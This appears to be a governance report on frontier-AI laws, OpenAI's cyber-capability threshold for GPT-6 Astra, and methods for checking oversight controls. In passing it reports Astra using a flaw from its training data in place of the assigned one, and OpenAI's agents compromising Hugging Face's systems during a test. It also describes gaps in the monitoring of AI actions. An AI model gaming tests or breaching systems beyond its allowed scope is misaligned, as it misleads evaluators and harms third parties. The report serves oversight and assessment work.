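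New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition. The bill lawmakers passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the switch to "catastrophic risk" and the threshold of more than 50 people. The amended law therefore covers smaller disasters but drops the ban on deployment, which was the closest either state came to a legally binding halt provision. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

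California and New York still require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In California, large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards and best practices, what thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it applies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the required frameworks and transparency reports are identical in the two states.

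The wording about standards is weak. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that the framework describes how the developer "approaches" these subjects. A developer could write "we consult the AI RMF where relevant" and probably meet the requirement. Readers would learn much more from a list of the subcategories the developer applies, with a reason for each one it leaves out, but neither law requires such a list.

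In California, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. This turns a voluntary promise into a testable duty. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, though not a very strong one, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue.

Davis Polk's *New York joins California* reports that a new office in New York's financial services department will help enforce the law. The department also supervises state-chartered banks and insurers, so it will be unusually well placed to notice when a developer reports a danger that banks using the developer's model don't know about.

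| Document | Who sets the threshold? | What must happen when a model crosses it? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley profile | The developer | Work should stop until the risk is manageable | Nobody, unless the developer publishes its results |
| EU code | The developer, with reasons | The developer must not proceed until it finds the risk acceptable | The AI Office |
| California and New York laws | The developer | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Readers of the framework; state officials enforce it |

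### Cyberattacks, from the law to a safeguard

Developers set the thresholds, so their own documents show how much of the legal concern becomes a test. OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which has a "High" level and a "Critical" level above it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

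According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

- find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal

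OpenAI's Critical threshold is based on what a model can do, while California's law is based on the damage caused. OpenAI connects the two through scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance with "multibillion-dollar consequences". The threshold is broader than the law in one respect, because a model that finds flaws for a criminal gang could be Critical even though the gang directs the attack.

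The threshold contains no numbers, so someone has to decide what "many" and "hardened" mean. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system and did not guide its research. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

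The security company Irregular tested Astra separately, with more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

Under a strict reading of "fully hardened", OpenAI could have cited Irregular and rated Astra High. It chose the higher rating instead, which was cautious and probably right, because a model may be able to do more than tests show. But the wording allowed either rating, and a company under more commercial pressure might choose differently on the same evidence.

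Astra's score of 100 percent on a public benchmark of known flaws deserves less weight than it seems to, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another from its training data instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. An assessor who sees a 100 percent score in a system card should look for this kind of follow-up.

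The safeguards have several layers. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers that check conversations for misuse, limits its most advanced cyber abilities to vetted users, and monitors the model for unauthorized actions of its own. In a test with prompts designed to trick models, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one got through would be:

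1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 percent

The figure isn't an estimate of actual misuse, because real attempts aren't independent and this test measured the model without its other protections. It does show why OpenAI needs those protections.

| Stage | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California law | An unsupervised cyberattack that harms more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion | How likely the attack must be |
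| OpenAI's threshold | Attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, or new attacks from a high-level goal | How many systems, and how hardened |
| OpenAI's expert tests | One browser and one operating system | Whether success there carries over to a power grid or a payment network |
| Safeguards | Refusals, classifiers, restricted access and monitoring | How much remaining risk is acceptable |

OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The decision rests partly on an internal report that the public can't see because some details could help attackers. This is a good reason for secrecy, but customers have to accept the conclusion without the full evidence.

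OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused certain training for two weeks after its AI agents, while taking a hacking test, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also held back some larger training runs until August 28, when new security requirements were in place. These pauses are close to what NIST means by ceasing until the risk is manageable. OpenAI chose when to begin and end them, which the AI RMF would also allow.

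### What twelve successful break-ins prove

Three months after the release, an outside test supported the Critical rating. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research organization, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Institute staff had reviewed the network's security design and planted no route for an attacker. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

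Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. But no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are good evidence of reliability. A model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the institute can be fairly confident that the true rate is at least that high under the same conditions. However, all 12 attempts were on one network, so they provide almost no information about how many other networks the model could breach, and OpenAI's first condition includes "many" systems. The result fits the second condition better, because the model planned and carried out a whole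 attack, though a critic could argue that a network without defenders isn't hardened.

The AI Security Institute also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, according to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This was the right way to test whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Measuring how dangerous the public version is requires a different test, in which a skilled attacker tries to get around active safeguards. A profile that requires "independent testing" should specify which test it means.

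### What a bank or a utility is told

Anyone can read OpenAI's system card, but much of it concerns biology tests and browser flaws. A utility that wants to run Astra as an agent needs a few practical details from the parts on safeguards:

- OpenAI does not monitor Astra for unauthorized actions on one of its programming interfaces, called Chat Completions.
- On another interface, some ways of sending requests produce alerts but don't let the monitor pause the agent automatically.
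- Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security staff, but they have to set this up.
- The monitor can miss harmful actions or react too late.

OpenAI also warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, especially long-running tasks. In a hypothetical example, a water utility uses an agent to schedule pump repairs overnight. At 2 a.m., the monitor mistakes a batch of changes for unauthorized activity and stops the agent. A person using ChatGPT could review the actions and continue, but a conversation run through the programming interface can't resume once it is stopped. The night operator therefore needs a manual procedure, and the software team may not know it has to write one.

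Some of this information has a natural place in existing profiles, and some doesn't.

| What the developer discloses | Who needs it | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring depends on the interface | The software team | MANAGE 3.1, on monitoring outside suppliers' AI |
| Safety checks can stop an agent | The shift supervisor | GOVERN 6.2, on contingency plans for outside AI; for a utility, also NIST's planned guidance on graceful degradation |
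| Alerts are available on request | The security team | MANAGE 4.1, on monitoring after deployment |
| The model is rated Critical for cyberattacks | The head of security | The Thwart part of NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI |
| The full safeguards report is internal | The purchasing officer | No obvious place |

A bank can file the first three items under the finance framework's control objectives for suppliers and monitoring. Those objectives may not call for a developer's capability rating, however, and a compliance officer who finds no field for one will probably leave it out.

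The Critical rating also matters to organizations that never buy the model. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A profile that starts from an AI inventory gives a utility that uses no AI nothing to do, even though attackers can use AI against its network. The warning has to reach the utility's security team through a cybersecurity profile instead, and in many organizations a different department manages that profile.

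A bank that buys a fraud tool built on Astra may never see OpenAI's alerts, because they go to the tool's maker, which is OpenAI's customer. The maker can tag its traffic so that OpenAI can tell end users apart. If it doesn't, one abusive user outside the bank could lead OpenAI to restrict the maker's whole account, and the bank would lose its fraud tool. The bank's contract could require the maker to tag its traffic and forward alerts.

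Finally, the information in system cards goes out of date quickly. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September, once to stress that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, 75 days after the first card. A bank that reviews its suppliers every January would have missed the original card, the revisions and the new model. A profile writer can prevent this by requiring both an annual review and a review within a set number of days after the developer publishes or changes a system card.

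## How to check a profile for lost meaning

When a source document changes, someone has to find out whether the controls built on it still do what it asks. Reading the two texts side by side often isn't enough, because a derived text tends to sound like its source. A reviewer can do better in six steps:

1. Split the source into clauses with one requirement each.
2. Trace each clause forward to a control and its evidence, and each control back to a source.
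3. Put the five questions to each pair: who must act, on what, on what trigger, how strictly, and shown by what evidence.
4. Have someone who has not seen the source reconstruct it from the controls.
5. Invent a system that passes every control and still violates the principle.
6. Record each change as declared or undeclared, with an owner.

Software engineers, survey researchers and safety engineers developed most of these techniques for their own work. The example below applies them to MAP 3.5 of the AI RMF, under which an organization's processes for human oversight are "defined, assessed, and documented" in line with its policies under Govern. The rest of the example is invented. A hospital association has adapted MAP 3.5 for its members, and one member uses AI to suggest a category for each mammogram, from normal to probable cancer. A radiologist confirms or changes the suggestion.

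### Tracing the clause in both directions

MAP 3.5 is one sentence with four requirements, since a hospital can define a process without ever assessing it.

| Part of MAP 3.5 | Association's profile | Hospital's control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define oversight processes | A clinician must review every AI suggestion before it affects care | A radiologist opens each mammogram and signs the category | Signature log |
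| Assess them | The hospital must review its oversight procedure every year | The imaging manager rereads the procedure each January | Dated signature |
| Document them | The hospital must keep the procedure in writing | The manager keeps it in the policy library | Current version |
| Follow the policies under Govern | Nothing | Nothing | None |

Software engineers call this traceability. wibas' *Maintain bidirectional traceability of requirements* describes the practice as checking both that the lower-level requirements completely address every source requirement and that each lower-level requirement has a valid source. The first, forward check reveals the empty last row. A reviewer who started from the hospital's controls would miss that row because it has no control.

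The backward check finds that the hospital also stores every AI suggestion for ten years, which the reviewer can't connect to anything in the profile. According to *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability*, an engineering guide, either a requirement is missing or someone has added something unnecessary, which engineers call "gold plating". If a records law requires the archive, the profile should cite it. If nobody can find a reason for the archive, the hospital is paying to store sensitive data it doesn't need.

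But a trace shows only that somebody has linked two texts. The second row passes because every cell is filled, even though rereading a procedure is a poor way to assess oversight. Scarfone and colleagues point out that mapping ordinary prose takes human interpretation, and the five questions give the reviewer a method for that interpretation.

| Question | "Assess" in MAP 3.5 | Hospital's control | Change |
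|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Nobody named | Imaging manager | Added detail |
| On what? | The oversight processes | The written procedure | Narrower, undeclared |
| What trigger? | None | Every January | Added detail |
| How strictly? | Voluntary | Mandatory under hospital policy | Stricter |
| What evidence? | None specified | Dated signature | Added detail |

The control loses meaning in the object, although the other four answers are firmer than NIST's and make it look like an improvement. NIST wants organizations to assess the process, which includes what radiologists actually do with the suggestions, but the hospital checks only the document that describes it. The association's wording made this easy, because "review its oversight procedure" can mean watching people work or rereading a file. The hospital chose the second meaning, which takes less work.

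### Reconstructing the source from the controls

Survey researchers have to check whether a question keeps its meaning in another language. In back-translation, as Behr and Hanke (2019) outline it, the translated questionnaire is translated back into the original language. Someone then compares the result with the original and corrects the first translation.

For the mammogram tool, a colleague from another department who has never read MAP 3.5 gets only the controls and the evidence. She writes down the rule she thinks they serve: "A radiologist must sign off every AI suggestion, and the hospital must keep its written instructions up to date." Her rule doesn't mention finding out whether the oversight works, so she has exposed the loss without knowing what to look for.

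Back-translation has a mixed record in surveys. In one of Behr and Hanke's examples, the translator had used the German word for an election campaign to translate "campaigning" in a question about social movements and charities. Back-translation caught the mistake because the word came back as "election campaigning". In another example, the German version of "I have felt downhearted and depressed" used "depressiv", which is closer to the illness than to a bad mood. Back-translation missed this because the sentence came back as "I've felt low and depressed".

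Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, studied the back-translation records of a large European survey. When other people repeated the comparison between the original text and the back-translation, they did not consistently find the same flaws. Direct checks of the translations by native speakers showed that back-translation had raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems.

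A version of the "depressiv" problem also occurs in profiles. If a control reads "The radiologist exercises human oversight", the colleague will write "Humans must oversee the AI", which matches NIST's clause almost perfectly even though she has no idea what the radiologist does. The reviewer can reduce this risk by asking her to describe what staff would do on an ordinary shift. If she can't, the control probably just repeats the principle.

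### Passing every control with useless oversight

Safety engineers in industries such as rail and nuclear power write assurance cases, which consist of a claim, such as "this signal is safe enough for this line", the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) describes how to build confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and trying to remove each one. A doubt can concern the claim itself, the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

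The hospital claims that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, and its evidence is the signature log. Someone may be signing in bulk, which the hospital could rule out by checking the signing times. It is harder to rule out that a radiologist looks at every image, signs honestly and still follows the AI when it is wrong.

The reviewer now invents a system that exploits this weakness. Radiologists have 30 seconds per mammogram. The AI's suggestion appears before the image, and anyone who disagrees has to fill in a two-page form. In a year, they sign 9,000 suggestions and change none. The hospital passes every control in the table even though its human oversight is worthless.

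The example is fair because even experienced doctors don't reliably notice bad suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Among inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The product was simulated and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic, but they are a good reason not to accept a signature as proof of oversight.

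The hospital might offer to add training or explanations. In a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians given correct recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases. The course didn't fully protect them, though the trial can't show how much it helped because everyone had taken it. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became less accurate by 11.3 percentage points when the AI was systematically biased. Explanations in the form of images gave them no significant protection.

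Asking the staff wouldn't settle the matter either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect AI recommendations but still accepted half of them.

A better control tests the oversight directly: "Every quarter, the quality officer must add 20 past mammograms with wrong AI suggestions to the normal reading list without telling the radiologists. If the radiologists correct fewer than 16, the software must hide the AI's suggestion until the radiologist has entered a category." The mammograms are old, so no patient is waiting for the result. With only 20 mammograms, a score of 16 is compatible with a true correction rate from about 58 to 92 percent, so the hospital should also look at several quarters together.

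*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) provides a template that could have exposed the problem earlier. Organizations use it to write down the purpose, goals and risks of the overseer's task. In its hiring example, one risk is that the overseer misses bad AI evaluations because there are many applicants and little time. Anyone who filled in that risk for the mammogram tool would have had to think about the 30 seconds.

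### Recording each change

The reviewer ends with a list in which every change has an owner.

| Change | Declared? | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assess the processes" became "review the procedure" | No | The association's profile editor | Add the test with planted errors |
| The link to Govern policies disappeared | No | The association's profile editor | Require hospitals to cite their AI policy |
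| "Human oversight" became review of every suggestion by a clinician | Yes, in the profile's introduction | The association's profile editor | Keep |
| The ten-year archive has no source | No | The hospital's records manager | Cite a law or delete the control by March |

The owner should be whoever can revise the text where the meaning changed. If the hospital corrected its own control and told nobody, the association's other members could keep rereading their procedures every January.

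### Two reviewers and fifty pairs

One careful person can do most of this alone, but nobody would know whether another careful person would reach the same results. To find out, two reviewers can label the same pairs separately as "kept" or "lost". These numbers are constructed:

| | Second reviewer: kept | Second reviewer: lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: kept | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| First reviewer: lost | 10 | 15 | 25 |
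| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

They agree on 35 of the 50 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.70. Some of that would happen by luck. The first reviewer chose "kept" for half of the pairs and the second for 60 percent, so if each had handed out labels at random in those proportions, their expected agreement would be:

(0.50 × 0.60) + (0.50 × 0.40) = 0.50

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for that luck, is:

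(0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 0.40 is at the top of "fair" on Landis and Koch's (1977) scale, which they admitted was arbitrary. The estimate is also rough because it uses only 50 pairs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.65.

In practice, this agreement is worse than "fair" suggests. The first reviewer marked 25 pairs as lost and the second marked 20, but only 15 pairs were on both lists. A manager who saw only one of the totals would have had no reason to doubt it. Yet half of the 30 pairs marked by at least one reviewer depend on who did the review, so neither list is reliable enough to use alone. Kappa also can't show which reviewer is right, or whether both missed the same problem.

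It makes sense to start repairs with the 15 losses that both reviewers marked. The reviewers should then discuss the 15 pairs they disagreed on, because most of the disagreements may come from different labeling habits. For example, the first reviewer may count any weaker evidence as a loss, while the second does so only if an assessor would notice. Once they agree on a rule, they need to test it on new pairs. Relabeling the old ones would mostly measure how well they remember the discussion.

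Experts have trouble agreeing on AI compliance too. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six people with legal training rated 120 invented pieces of technical documentation, with three raters per piece, from 1 to 5 for compliance with an article of the EU AI Act. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for several raters and ordered scales, was 0.651. Two raters had opposite biases that accounted for much of the disagreement, and without them alpha rose to 0.786. One credit-scoring system received a 1 from one expert and a 5 from the other two.

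Other groups of raters have agreed more closely. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers gave identical ratings in 85.4 percent of the cases that two of them rated, with alphas of 0.75 and 0.83 for two sets of reports. In *SpecEval* (2025), however, kappa was low because most of the AI responses that people judged were compliant. A profile in which nearly every clause is intact would lower kappa in the same way.

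### What the check costs

If the 72 subcategories of the AI RMF contain three requirements each, a full review covers 216 pairs. At 15 minutes per pair, that takes one reviewer 54 hours, or 108 hours in total if two reviewers each check every pair. These figures exclude the time needed to reconstruct clauses or invent systems. A large bank could staff such a review, but a rural hospital probably couldn't.

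The second reviewer can check a sample of the pairs. For *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), at least one expert labeled each of 597 test questions, and at least two labeled a random 20 percent so that the team could calculate kappa. Twenty percent of 216 pairs is 43, which would take the second reviewer about 11 hours. Anyone with less time should start with the clauses whose failure could injure someone. An association can also review the profile once for all its members, so that each hospital has to check only its own controls.

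A language model could serve as a cheap extra reviewer. Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same task as their legal experts, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on all but 7 of the 120 documents. But another, o3 mini, gave a higher compliance score than the experts in 54.2 percent of cases and a lower one in 1.7 percent. Newer models may well do better, but a hospital should still test its chosen model on clauses known to have lost meaning, because a lenient reviewer could miss such losses.

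Ready-made compliance checkers are a poor substitute. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 online tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Ten covered the Act's high-risk classification, but only four or five covered each article on matters such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight. They also collected 48 reports from eight of the tools and found that words like "must" and "should" usually appeared in statements of duties, not in steps a user could carry out. A hospital could learn from such a report that it needs human oversight, but not how to provide it.

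### Vague sources and paid reviewers

MAP 3.5 does not specify what counts as human oversight. A profile could repeat it word for word and still let a hospital count a glance at the screen as oversight, and a reviewer who compared the two texts would find no lost meaning. Two reviewers could disagree about such a clause without either being wrong. They should agree on an interpretation before they start and record it as their own, so that nobody mistakes it for NIST's.

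A reviewer may also have a reason not to find anything. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, that those auditors reported 7 percent of plants exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 percent. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the reports, and accurate auditors earned a bonus in the second year, according to 3ie (2019), which evaluates development programs. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

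AI auditing has few of these protections. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, found that most auditors were neither external nor independent and over 66 percent of the audits were only concepts or proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on the other services the auditor can sell to that company.

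The hospital association could copy the Gujarat design by paying reviewers from members' fees and assigning them at random. Rechecking their work would be harder, because an inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again but no instrument measures lost meaning. The second check would be another person's judgment, subject to the disagreement that kappa measures.

### Do AI controls change outcomes?

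A control can match its source perfectly and still prevent no harm. Very little research from 2025 and 2026 tests whether AI governance controls change outcomes, and the closest studies have serious limits.

Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested AI agents on simulated health care paperwork with and without a written governance procedure. On requests for an insurer's approval before treatment, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10 of 25 tasks with the procedure and 6 without it. Two other models improved from 3 to 8. The procedure made some models worse on other kinds of paperwork. A weaker model got no reliable benefit from the full procedure, but a single sentence telling it to check that its entries had been saved raised its successes from 2 to 4 out of 20.

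The largest gain came from replacing the general procedure with a description of what "done" meant for each case, based on that case's own policy and published standards. Opus 4.8 then completed 17 of the 25 approval tasks. This is weak evidence that specific, testable clauses work better than long general ones, because the samples are tiny and the agents usually had one attempt per task. The study measured finished paperwork, so it can't show whether any patient would have been better off.

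In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used keywords and other data to code 480 reported AI incidents for signs of compliance with the EU AI Act, the AI RMF and Europe's data protection law. Organizations had discovered only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Of those 24, 87.5 percent showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's duty to monitor systems after release, compared with 5.3 percent of the other 456.

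The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers coded monitoring partly by how each incident was discovered. An organization that found its own problem was therefore almost certain to count as one that monitors. The sample also contains only incidents, so it can't show how many failures monitoring prevented. The researchers also coded MANAGE 1 of the AI RMF as ongoing monitoring, although NIST uses that category for prioritizing and responding to risks and puts monitoring after deployment under MANAGE 4.1. Checking their categories against the AI RMF would have revealed this mismatch.

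A group of hospitals could get more direct evidence from the planted mammograms. It could randomly choose half of its radiologists to enter their own category before they see the AI's suggestion, then compare how many planted errors each half corrects. It should also record how long each reading takes, because a control that catches more errors could still harm patients if it doubles the wait for results.
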